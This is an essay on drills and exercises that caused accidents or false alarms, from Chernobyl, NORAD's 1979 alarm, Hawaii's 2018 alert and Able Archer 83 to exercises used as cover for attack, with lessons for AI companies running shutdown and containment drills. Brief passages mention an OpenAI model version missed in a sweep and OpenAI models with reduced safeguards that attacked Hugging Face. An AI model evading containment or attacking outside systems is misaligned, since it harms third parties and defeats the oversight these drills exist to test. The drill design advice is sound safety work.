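Most of the failures after Cygnus were administrative, and fairly simple rules could have prevented some of them. Each finding needs one person responsible for fixing it, a deadline, and a retest to show whether the fix worked. Lesson 18 from Cygnus, about counting places in social care, had none of these. The right-hand column below shows how officials could have written it.

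| | Lesson 18 in the 2017 report | A version that officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Develop a method for assessing social care capacity in a pandemic. | Count the free places in any area within 24 hours, including those in private homes. |
| Owner | Two government departments and the directors of adult social services, working with the devolved governments | One named official in the Department of Health |
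| Date | None | 31 January 2018 |
| Retest | None | Ask eight areas for a count without warning, then phone 50 care homes to check the figures. |
| If the retest fails | Not specified | The official tells the health secretary why and sets a new date within a month. |

The retest is a partial drill that would take a few days and needs no pandemic scenario. It would also prevent officials from closing the lesson just by writing guidance, because the lesson would stay open if the areas couldn't produce a count or if the care homes gave very different numbers.

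A named official can't fix a problem that depends on someone else's money. HHS needed Congress to provide the $10 billion, and giving a civil servant a deadline would not have produced it. In such cases, the official should get a decision from whoever controls the money and record it. A small team with 22 lessons may also have to drop some of them. It should say openly which ones it has rejected so that ministers can object, which they probably won't do if those lessons are marked "work in progress".

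An AI company could use the same rules. After its sweep missed one version of its research model in July, OpenAI could have given its head of infrastructure 30 days to list everywhere the model was running, then had another team search for it as the retest. The company should reopen the finding whenever it replaces the model or moves it to new servers, since the old list would no longer be reliable.

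## Tests that caused an accident or a false alarm: Chernobyl, NORAD and Hawaii

Britain's and America's pandemic exercises were safe to hold, but other tests have been dangerous. One ended in the explosion at Chernobyl, another put a simulated Soviet missile attack on live American warning screens, and a third led to an alert telling people across Hawaii to take shelter from a missile that didn't exist.

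### Chernobyl: carrying on at the wrong power

Soviet engineers wanted a reactor's slowing turbine to power the cooling pumps after a power cut, until the diesel generators started. Tests on Chernobyl's third reactor in 1982 showed that the turbine couldn't supply enough power for long enough. The fourth reactor entered service in December 1983 without such a test. Engineers tried improved equipment in 1984 and 1985, then planned another attempt for 25 April 1986, just before the fourth reactor was due to shut down for maintenance.

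These details come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7, a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1986 the group had largely accepted the Soviet view that the operators were to blame. In this revised report, it put more weight on the reactor's design.

The operators began lowering the reactor's power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency cooling system, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as a precaution against the test setting it off by mistake. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until 11:10 p.m.

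The delay moved the test from the day shift to the night shift, which took over at midnight. At 12:28 a.m., while operators were switching between automatic control systems, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts instead of the 700 required for the test. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the nuclear reaction, was building up in the core and holding the power down. The operators compensated by withdrawing most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. By 1:03 a.m. they had reached 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test at that level.

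This left the equivalent of eight rods in the core, according to a calculation made after the accident, when the minimum was 15. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and took at least ten minutes.

Two design faults made the situation far more dangerous. Under these conditions, more steam in the cooling water raised the reactor's power, which produced more steam. The control rods also had graphite sections attached below them. When a fully withdrawn rod began to drop, the graphite displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons, so an emergency stop could briefly increase the power in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered the control rod fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants that he would correct it, but he never did.

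The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. As the turbine slowed, so did the four pumps it was powering, and more of the cooling water turned to steam. After 36 seconds, an operator pressed the emergency stop button, which started inserting the control rods. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but after nine seconds the instruments showed a ruptured fuel channel. The IAEA's advisers think inserting the rods was probably decisive in causing the accident, although nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

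The protections that operators had switched off mattered less than having the rods in the right position, a safeguard they had given up without realising it. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling. The advisers don't believe this affected the accident, though they criticise the staff for leaving the cooling off for 11 hours. Operators had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the advisers thought this signal would have saved the reactor, but they later concluded that, with those rods, it might only have destroyed the reactor half a minute sooner.

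The staff's clearest mistake was to continue the test at 200 megawatts. The advisers write that the staff "did not stop and think", and that when a test changes, it should stop until someone has properly reviewed the change. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, later disputed the advisers' account of the cooling water in Nuclear Engineering International. Even if he was right about the water, the reactor was not in the condition the plan required.

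A Soviet commission found nothing wrong with the basic idea of the Chernobyl test, but concluded that the people who planned it didn't understand how the reactor would behave. Regulations hadn't required the plant to get the reactor designers' approval. An AI company could make a similar mistake by running a drill that only revokes a few passwords, without checking whether a safety filter uses one of them to log in.

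### NORAD: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The data came from a test of new warning software. The U.S. Space Force says the test should have run on an off-line backup system.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation was already running as part of a test when it somehow reached the live display. The paper says newspapers distorted this when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and his staff couldn't reproduce it.

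Officers could tell the attack was false because the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces received some data directly from the sensors. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo published in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at both places had noticed that the warning didn't make sense. The satellites that detect missile launches were working normally and showed none, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. An emergency conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, possibly counting from when the test data appeared.

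NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". (Able Archer, four years later, caused alarm in Moscow even though the exercise went as planned.)

Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds. Afterwards, the Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. NORAD also built a test centre in Colorado Springs, away from its underground headquarters. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) said this should prevent a repeat. By 1985, GAO put the cost of fixing the test arrangements and a faulty computer chip at more than $16 million.

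That chip had caused a false alarm on 3 June 1980. NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June there was another false alarm, so bomber crews had to take precautions again. Another simulation had caused confusion in March 1980, during tests of a new radar, when the system treated a simulated target as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). This did no harm because the radar wasn't yet in service.

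Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring overall, since people had caught the error before it could do serious damage. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. The alarm showed that officers could check a false warning quickly, but it was a single case on a fairly quiet day.

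### Hawaii: "This is not a drill"

Hawaii's emergency agency had been practising its response to a missile attack for months, often without warning staff. On Saturday 13 January 2018, the night supervisor planned a surprise drill for the 8 a.m. shift change because responding then would be difficult. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone networks, investigated the incident, and *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented its early findings. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift, so he wasn't there to supervise his own staff when it began.

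The night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the script for a real alert, including the words "this is not a drill". One officer later wrote that he had heard those words but not "exercise". He opened a menu that listed test and live alerts together and chose the live one. The software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He clicked yes, and at 8:07 the warning went out to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

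The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), describes the officer as a poor performer who had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The FCC's final report accepts that he believed the threat was real. If so, a clearer question on the screen might not have stopped him, because he would have wanted to send a real alert. In testimony titled *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) argues that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the mistake, since everyone else knew it was a drill.

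Staff cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Governor David Ige didn't share it until 8:24 because he had forgotten his Twitter password. The correction reached phones and broadcasters at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

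Oliveira partly blames the delay on the agency's mistaken belief that it had to consult FEMA, but this probably added only a few minutes. According to Wiley's timeline, 20 minutes passed before staff met to discuss a second message. They took another four to choose the type of message and get FEMA's agreement, and 14 more to write and send it. A message written in advance, with someone authorised to send it, could have saved most of the 38 minutes.

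The agency had completed the drill successfully 26 times. That was limited evidence of reliability, because a procedure that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 26 per cent chance of passing 26 trials in a row. The drills covered only the first seven of the checklist's 20 steps. Staff simulated the siren, the calls to the counties and most of the other steps, but they used the actual alert system. They never practised ending an alert, and the checklist had no step for correcting a false one. Planners at the agency had noticed the need for an all-clear message, but nobody had written one.

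### Rules for AI drills

A company should keep its drills separate from its live controls. Staff could use a login that can stop only the servers in the drill. Simulated alerts also need a label that software can read. Otherwise, a company that automates its shutdowns, as OpenAI plans to, could shut down a real model because of a fake alert. Using a practice console doesn't test the real one, so the company should test the real shutdown command in a separate live drill, with limits like those Netflix uses to stop its experiments.

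Every message, including forwarded emails and short chat messages, should say it is part of an exercise, because people may join late or hear only part of a call. The FCC also recommended limiting who can write or change drill messages, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*. Participants should use phrases such as "this is not a drill" only for a real emergency that begins during the exercise. The messages, like the drill plan, should stay where the model can't read them.

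Before the drill starts, staff should write the message that would correct a false alarm, practise sending it, and name someone who can send it without asking permission. The correction has to go out through every channel that carried the alarm. In June 2026, cloud providers and GitHub, as well as Anthropic, told customers about Anthropic's suspension, so a mistaken shutdown notice could spread the same way. Turning the model back on would not be enough, because a hospital that has gone back to paper records may not notice that the model is working again.

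Staff should never disable one safeguard on a live system to test another, because a safeguard is most likely to be needed when a test goes wrong. Chernobyl is weaker evidence for this rule than it appears, since the disconnected cooling system probably made no difference. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards because OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to contain them. If staff need to switch off a login system to test the backup, they should do it on a copy.

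The company should also decide in advance which changes will cancel a drill. Suppose it plans to withdraw a model from a small group of servers at 10 a.m., when the older model that will take over is at half its capacity. A large customer asks for a delay. By 6 p.m. the older model is at 80 per cent, the engineer who wrote the plan has gone home, and someone suggests withdrawing the model from fewer servers instead. Each change may look manageable, but nobody has reviewed them together. The plan could require rescheduling after a two-hour delay, a change of shift or a higher starting load. Someone other than the person who wants the drill's results should enforce this rule.

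### Do labels make drills too easy?

The obvious objection to labelled exercises is that people behave differently when they know an emergency isn't real. NORAD's false alarm supports this, because the officers weren't expecting a simulation and so it tested their judgment better than a labelled exercise could have. But it also sent up fighters and worried Moscow, which are serious consequences to accept for a better test.

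A drill can still be a surprise when its messages are labelled as an exercise. A company can phone its security chief at four in the morning and say "exercise" in the first sentence. The call will show whether she answers, whether she can log in and how long she takes to find the person with shutdown authority. The label affects the result more when the drill tests whether an analyst recognises a problem or whether a manager will stop an expensive training run.

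For those decisions, a company could make a limited exception and send one analyst an unlabelled alert. The analyst's controls should affect only a copy of the system, and someone running the exercise should be ready to intercept the first call or message. Supervisors should know about the test beforehand, as Hawaii now requires. These tests should be rare, because staff who receive a fake alert every week may assume that a real one is fake.

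With the same precautions, Hawaii could have learned a great deal from its drill. Three officers heard the recording, and one of them thought the attack was real. If he had been using a terminal that couldn't send alerts to the public, his mistake would have exposed the problem without causing a false alarm.

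## Able Archer 83: a NATO exercise and the Soviet reaction

Able Archer 83 was a NATO rehearsal for releasing nuclear weapons. Unlike Hawaii's missile drill, it didn't confuse the people taking part. The Soviets may have misunderstood the exercise, and historians still disagree about how serious any misunderstanding was.

### What NATO rehearsed

NATO held Able Archer every year, and the 1983 exercise ran from 2 to 11 November. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters send each other orders while most troops stay where they are. The closest type of AI exercise is a functional exercise. Able Archer 83 came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of much larger manoeuvres for which the United States had moved thousands of soldiers to Europe.

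*The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), by the historian Simon Miles, describes a scenario in which fighting between Soviet and American allies in Yemen, Syria and Iran draws in the superpowers. Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then cross into West Germany. NATO responds with a limited nuclear attack, and when that fails to stop the advance, commanders order a much larger one. They carried out this second attack on paper on the morning of 11 November, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

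Some of the procedures were new. A British summary from March 1984, republished by the National Security Archive, explains that NATO had substantially changed its message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years, the forces in the scenario started at the highest alert level. In 1983, messages raised them to it one level at a time, so anyone listening could follow NATO's apparent progress from peace to the edge of nuclear war. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, some US aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

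It isn't clear whether anyone in Washington considered how this would look from Moscow. Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the National Security Council kept President Reagan and other leaders out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. His source is a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But at about the same time, McFarlane told the advisory board that he couldn't remember hearing about Able Archer.

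Soviet bloc intelligence could see much of the exercise. Soviet units routinely listened to NATO's practice messages about releasing nuclear weapons. An East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels reported no sign of preparations for war. Miles also cites a Soviet general who said the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order.

### A tense year and a list of warning signs

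The Soviet Union had reasons to be nervous in 1983. In March, Reagan called it an "evil empire" and announced plans for a defence against nuclear missiles. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to the advisory board, the Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning time for an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles couldn't reach Moscow from there, but Soviet sources credited them with a longer range. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and hadn't appeared in public since August.

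Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack under a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent its London station a standing order to look for NATO preparations for such an attack. The station had to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing new.

The KGB and its allies drew up lists of warning signs. Miles considered some sensible, such as unusual maintenance of nuclear missiles, and others odd. Officers were to watch for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections. By 1986 the list had 292 items.

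Each item makes some sense. A government preparing for nuclear war might well collect blood, for example, but hospitals also collect it in peacetime. Suppose that each of the 292 signs has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others. About six would appear in an average week, and a week with none would occur about once every seven years.

An exercise makes the problem worse because it produces many signs at once. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack in a given week at one in 10,000, and thinks each sign is twice as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. Ten independent signs would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance of an attack to about 9 per cent. But if all ten come from the same annual exercise, they are little more evidence than one sign, and the chance is only about one in 5,000. An analyst who only counts the signs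 on a checklist can't tell these two cases apart.

RYaN also encouraged officers to find something to report. The advisory board reports that the London station passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list. In March 1984, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. KGB reports usually left out specific sources, so headquarters could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. Most of the London officers had become sceptical of the programme but kept sending whatever they could find. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which worried them further.

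These examples date from four months after Able Archer, so they show how the reporting worked but not what Moscow believed in November 1983. Miles argues that RYaN was then still a research project, mainly about using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. The advisory board, by contrast, had heard that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, was already receiving monthly scores of Soviet strength relative to America's from a KGB computer model. Miles makes a good case that the computer system wasn't ready to set off an alarm, but officers abroad were already collecting warning signs by hand.

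A better checklist would have included signs of peace. For example, Margaret Thatcher spent two days of that week meeting the West German chancellor in Bonn, which Britain's prime minister would have been unlikely to do if she expected a nuclear war.

### The Soviet alert

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. They were ordered to run their command posts around the clock and to have one armed squadron per regiment ready to attack within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and American analysts suspected it was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before.

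These details come from a January 1989 memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had been head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe. The State Department published it in an *Editorial Note* (2021). Perroots also describes an American report that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

The advisory board adds that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviet bloc flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier Able Archers. But American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation, which most analysts would have expected before a major war.

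American intelligence was slow to recognize the scale of the Soviet reaction. The report on the 4th Air Army was dated 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended. American intelligence also took about a week to notice the suspension of flights, partly because it overlapped with a weekend and the 7 November holiday for the Russian Revolution, when few aircraft would have flown anyway.

### Perroots advises waiting

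On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read about the alert in East Germany. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise their own forces' readiness. Perroots said they should watch the situation carefully, but there wasn't enough evidence for a real alert.

In his memo he was less sure. If he had known in November what he learned later, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." He hadn't known about the nuclear preparations in Poland, or that, according to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from an alert level called State Orange. NATO was simulating that level when Minter asked his question. If American crews had started arming aircraft, the Soviet side would have seen real preparations that matched the ones it feared.

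The advisory board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The CIA's reply to his memo, which the State Department also published, summed up his own view as "a correct judgment but for the wrong reasons". He deserves slightly more credit than either description gives him, because he had a plausible innocent explanation for the alert, knew of unusual activity in only one part of the Soviet forces, and kept watching.

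The board proposed making such judgments more systematically. Analysts should write down each plausible explanation for the other side's behaviour, estimate how likely it is, and ask what would happen if they wrongly rejected it. In Perroots's position, waiting would have done almost no harm if the Soviet alert was a routine precaution. If Soviet commanders were frightened, raising the American alert could have confirmed their fears. Waiting was worse only if the Soviets were about to attack, because NATO would have lost time to prepare. With little evidence of an attack, he was right to wait. He could still have recommended an alert the next day, whereas the effect of an alert the Soviets had already seen would have been impossible to undo.

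Restraint isn't always right. An officer who had seen missiles leaving their bases across the Soviet Union would have had a much harder choice. The peaceful outcome also doesn't prove that an American alert would have led to war, since nobody tried one.

### What the historians rely on

American intelligence analysts initially concluded, in a May 1984 estimate, that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They pointed out that only selected air units had raised their readiness. The advisory board objected that the analysts had not worked out what careful defensive preparations would look like. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the board had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", though it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

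Nate Jones edited a book of documents on the exercise and spent years trying to get more released. In a 2013 article posted by the National Security Archive, he argues that Soviet fear and aggressive Western policies greatly increased the risk of nuclear war through miscalculation. He relies mostly on American and British records. These are good evidence of what Soviet forces did, because the West was listening to those forces, but weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

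Miles found in archives in the former Eastern bloc that East German officers knew the script beforehand. They wrote that rehearsing nuclear war served the exercise's objectives and didn't reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A Czechoslovak intelligence report on Autumn Forge gave Able Archer barely more than a page. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, was entirely about domestic matters. Former Soviet officials also denied that anyone expected an attack. One from military intelligence told an interviewer that he didn't understand the special interest in this exercise.

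The Politburo records are the strongest part of Miles's case. It's hard to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered starting a nuclear war and then spent their next meeting choosing members of the legislature. Andropov was too ill to attend, so he might have discussed the exercise at his bedside, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. The interviews are weaker evidence, because many took place more than twenty years later and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked. Another weakness is that the East German assessment's title refers to a different exercise, although Miles explains that analysts there treated the two together.

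Much of the disagreement is about Gordievsky, who spied for Britain from inside the KGB's London station. He remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, which he linked to preparations for a nuclear first strike. Nobody has found the telegram. The historian Mark Kramer, whose argument Miles finds convincing, thinks KGB officers had passed on unfounded rumours and Gordievsky misread them.

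But Gordievsky didn't know about the Soviet military alert, as Perroots emphasised. The evidence for the alert came mainly from intercepted communications, so it doesn't depend on his account. The 2021 release gave a much clearer picture of the alert by adding details of the armed squadrons and the nuclear preparations in Poland. Miles restated his case a month later. These details don't refute it, because air force commanders could have ordered such measures without the Politburo expecting an attack.

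The same release has since become harder to find. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to give the National Security Archive an original copy of the memo. The State Department then removed all 15 pages about the exercise from its published history, and the history reappeared online without them in January 2025, according to Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. In November 2025 the National Security Archive posted copies of the pages on its own website, along with a CIA study the public hadn't seen before. According to the study, it was unclear how far the war scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

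Other records are still closed. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and censors blacked out many of the Soviet military measures in the advisory board's report. The fullest British intelligence report was still secret when Jones wrote, and he suspected that it and other closed records might make the danger look worse. Miles reports that Gordon Barrass, a former member of the committee that produced the British report, has called it reassuring. Releasing it would at least settle that disagreement.

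### Alarm, readiness and near-war

People who call Able Archer a near miss often treat three separate claims as one: that the Soviets watched the exercise with alarm, that the exercise changed Soviet military readiness, and that it nearly caused a war.

Soviet intelligence certainly watched the exercise closely, and some officers were probably frightened, but the evidence suggests that the Politburo was not. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff that NATO's exercises the previous year had been hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. The National Security Archive treats this as evidence of real fear, though the colonel was also repeating a line from his defence minister.

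The claim that Soviet forces raised their readiness has by far the best support. The State Department historians wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, and even Miles accepts that some units raised their alert level. But he thinks they were responding to NATO's manoeuvres in the usual way and reminding Washington that they were ready. Missile crews were told that the alert was because of the November holiday.

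Neither explanation is fully convincing. The holiday comes every year, so it can't explain why 1983 was different. The advisory board also found that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the measures to be kept secret from American intelligence, which would make little sense if they were meant as a message to Washington. Miles's argument from timing is better. He writes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened commander would have kept his forces ready. But by the board's account, the flight ban lasted until the 10th, so at least one precaution seems to have continued into the most dangerous part of the exercise.

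The weakest claim is that the exercise nearly caused a war. No available document shows a Soviet leader considering a first strike because of Able Archer. It is still possible that an accident or an American counter-alert would have led local commanders to misjudge each other. Perroots took that possibility seriously, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it was.

The claim about readiness matters most for someone planning a drill. An exercise can prompt another country's forces to arm aircraft even if that country's leaders aren't worried, and the country holding the exercise then has to interpret that response. Planners should therefore list what outsiders will be able to see, especially anything that has changed since the last exercise. They should also decide beforehand which foreign reactions would make them pause, and who will watch for those reactions. In 1983 the officers running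 Able Archer had received no guidance on what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean.

Planners can also choose a better date. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the 7 November holiday, so that a sudden halt in Soviet flying would stand out. By the spring of 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises.

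## Exercises used as cover for attack, and the rules on giving notice

Soviet officers had good reason to think that an exercise could hide an attack. Their army had used exercises to move troops into position before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Egypt attacked Israel under cover of an exercise in 1973, and Russia did the same to Ukraine in 2022. European governments have negotiated rules to help them tell a drill from an attack, but the rules have loopholes and Russia no longer follows them.

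### Egypt's exercises in 1973

Israel relied heavily on reservists, so mobilising took many people away from their jobs. In the spring of 1973 Egypt massed troops near the Suez Canal. Israel called up some of its reserves in May, although its military intelligence directorate thought war unlikely. No attack came, so Israel had paid for a mobilisation it turned out not to need, and the directorate's assessment seemed correct.

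Egypt kept holding exercises. Its newspapers announced one called Tahrir 41 for 1 to 7 October, according to an article excerpted on the annotation site Hypothesis. Aryeh Shalev, a senior Israeli intelligence officer, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the latest build-up was part of the exercise. He judged the risk of war to be "low" and reminded her that the intelligence directorate had been right in May. On 6 October Egyptian forces crossed the canal while Syria attacked in the north.

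American analysts had seen many of the same signs. On 4 October US intelligence agencies called a major war "unlikely for the immediate future", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). The next day the CIA wrote in a bulletin that the Egyptian activity might be "more realistic than previous exercises" but didn't look like preparation for an offensive. Charles Allen, who worked on both documents, later said that Israel's vigorous replies to American questions had "a tremendous effect" on the CIA's assessments, according to WMRA (2013). Because the American analysts were partly relying on the Israelis, the agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

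Analysts could attribute almost anything they saw to the exercise. When Egypt put its air force and air defences on alert, a CIA briefing quoted by Tablet suggested that Cairo was guarding against an Israeli reaction to the exercise. A post-mortem that December, cited in a CIA (2012) overview of the war, called the available intelligence "plentiful" and "ominous" but the conclusions "starkly wrong".

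Both countries' analysts also believed that Egypt wouldn't start a war it was likely to lose. Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) describes an Israeli theory that the borders won in 1967 were so secure that any attack would fail, which would deter Egypt from trying. The CIA admits in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that its analysts never explored whether Arab leaders might risk defeat to achieve political goals.

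Even if the risk had really been low, Israel might have been wise to mobilise. Suppose a needless mobilisation did one-hundredth as much harm as being caught unprepared. Calling up the reserves would then make sense whenever the chance of an attack was above 1 per cent, which many people would call low. However, an enemy can exploit this policy by holding an exercise every two weeks until its neighbour can no longer keep mobilising. Mobilising can also frighten the other side, which is why waiting was sensible for the Americans during Able Archer.

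Israel had the cheaper option of gathering more intelligence, but according to the article on Hypothesis, it left some of its most sensitive listening systems switched off.

### What the Vienna Document requires

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, contains the main European rules on military exercises. It is politically binding on the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States, and covers activities in Europe and Central Asia.

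Under the Vienna Document, a state must notify all the others at least 42 days before an activity that reaches any one of the levels in the middle column below. If the activity reaches any of the higher levels in the right column, the state must also invite the others to send observers (Shakirov, 2019, *The Future of the Vienna Document*).

| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
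|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

States must invite observers to amphibious landings, helicopter landings and parachute assaults that involve 3,500 or more troops. Each year, states also exchange calendars of their larger exercises, and each must accept at least three inspections. A state worried about unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting.

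The rules exempt unannounced exercises from advance notice. If commanders give their own troops no warning, the state only has to notify others when the activity begins, and it doesn't have to invite observers if the activity lasts less than 72 hours. Surprise exercises test readiness better, but up to 72 hours without observers is also very useful to an attacker.

Western officials complained that Russia held so many unannounced checks that it violated the spirit of the document. NATO officials also accused Russia of keeping its exercises just below 13,000 troops, and said it hadn't held one above that level since 1991. Shakirov replies that Russia was complying with its formal commitments, but suggests it could reassure its neighbours by inviting observers to a large exercise.

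Planners can also avoid having to give notice by splitting an exercise into parts. Graef (2025) explains in *From crisis to strategy* that the thresholds apply to a "single activity" under a "single operational command", and that only the country where it takes place has to give notice. Four exercises of 8,900 troops each, under separate commands, could therefore involve 35,600 troops without requiring notice. NATO exercises that cross several borders can be exempt for the same reason.

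Governments have known about these problems for years. Germany and 33 other states proposed an update to the Vienna Document in 2019, but Russia rejected it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Russia wanted any update to be part of a wider settlement that included changes in NATO's policy towards Russia.

### Russian troops in Belarus, February 2022

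Russia and Belarus scheduled a joint exercise called Union Resolve for 10 to 20 February 2022. Russia's Defence Ministry described it as practice in repelling external aggression. Saudi Gazette (2022) reported that NATO expected Russia to send 30,000 combat troops, along with fighter jets and Iskander missiles, in what was probably its largest deployment to Belarus since the Cold War. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had said the exercise would stay within the Vienna Document's limits, according to Motolko Help's *The Baltic states activated the risk reduction mechanism of the Vienna Document*.

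On 9 February Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia formally asked Belarus to explain the build-up. Belarus replied within the 48 hours allowed, but the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2022) complained that the answer left out how many troops were taking part and when the Russians would go home.

Belarus defended itself at a meeting on 14 February. In the Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022), it insisted that the exercise was too small to require notice and accused the Baltic states of politicising it. It pointed out that it had invited observers and accredited more than 150 media representatives from 17 countries. It also recalled that other states had ignored some of its own questions under the same procedure in 1999. (Those questions were about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, so that case also involved states at war.)

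The OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records what other governments had noticed by 16 February. A Belarusian general had said publicly that almost all of his country's armed forces would take part, which was hard to reconcile with a total of fewer than 9,000 troops. Ukraine counted 15 Russian battalion tactical groups in Belarus, mostly near Ukraine's northern border. Belarus said that some Russian units were helping to defend the border and weren't part of the exercise, which would have kept them out of the total. Belarus had also refused a Latvian inspection because of COVID-19, while holding a huge exercise. Russia didn't attend the meeting.

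Ukraine was also suspicious because of Russia's Zapad 2021 exercise. Russia had promised that the troops and equipment would return to their bases afterwards, but Ukraine said most of the weapons and equipment had stayed where they were.

Lithuanian and Latvian inspectors watched part of Union Resolve at a range in western Belarus on 19 February. They asked again how many troops were involved and got no answer, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. After their visit, Russia and Belarus announced that the Russian forces would stay longer. On 24 February Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine and advanced on Kyiv.

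Unlike Israel in 1973, the governments asking questions took the danger seriously. The United States estimated that Russia had well over 150,000 troops along Ukraine's borders, so the exercise was only one part of a much larger build-up. The Vienna Document couldn't stop the invasion, but it required Belarus to answer questions that a country holding an innocent exercise could have answered quickly, so Belarus's failure to answer them was useful evidence.

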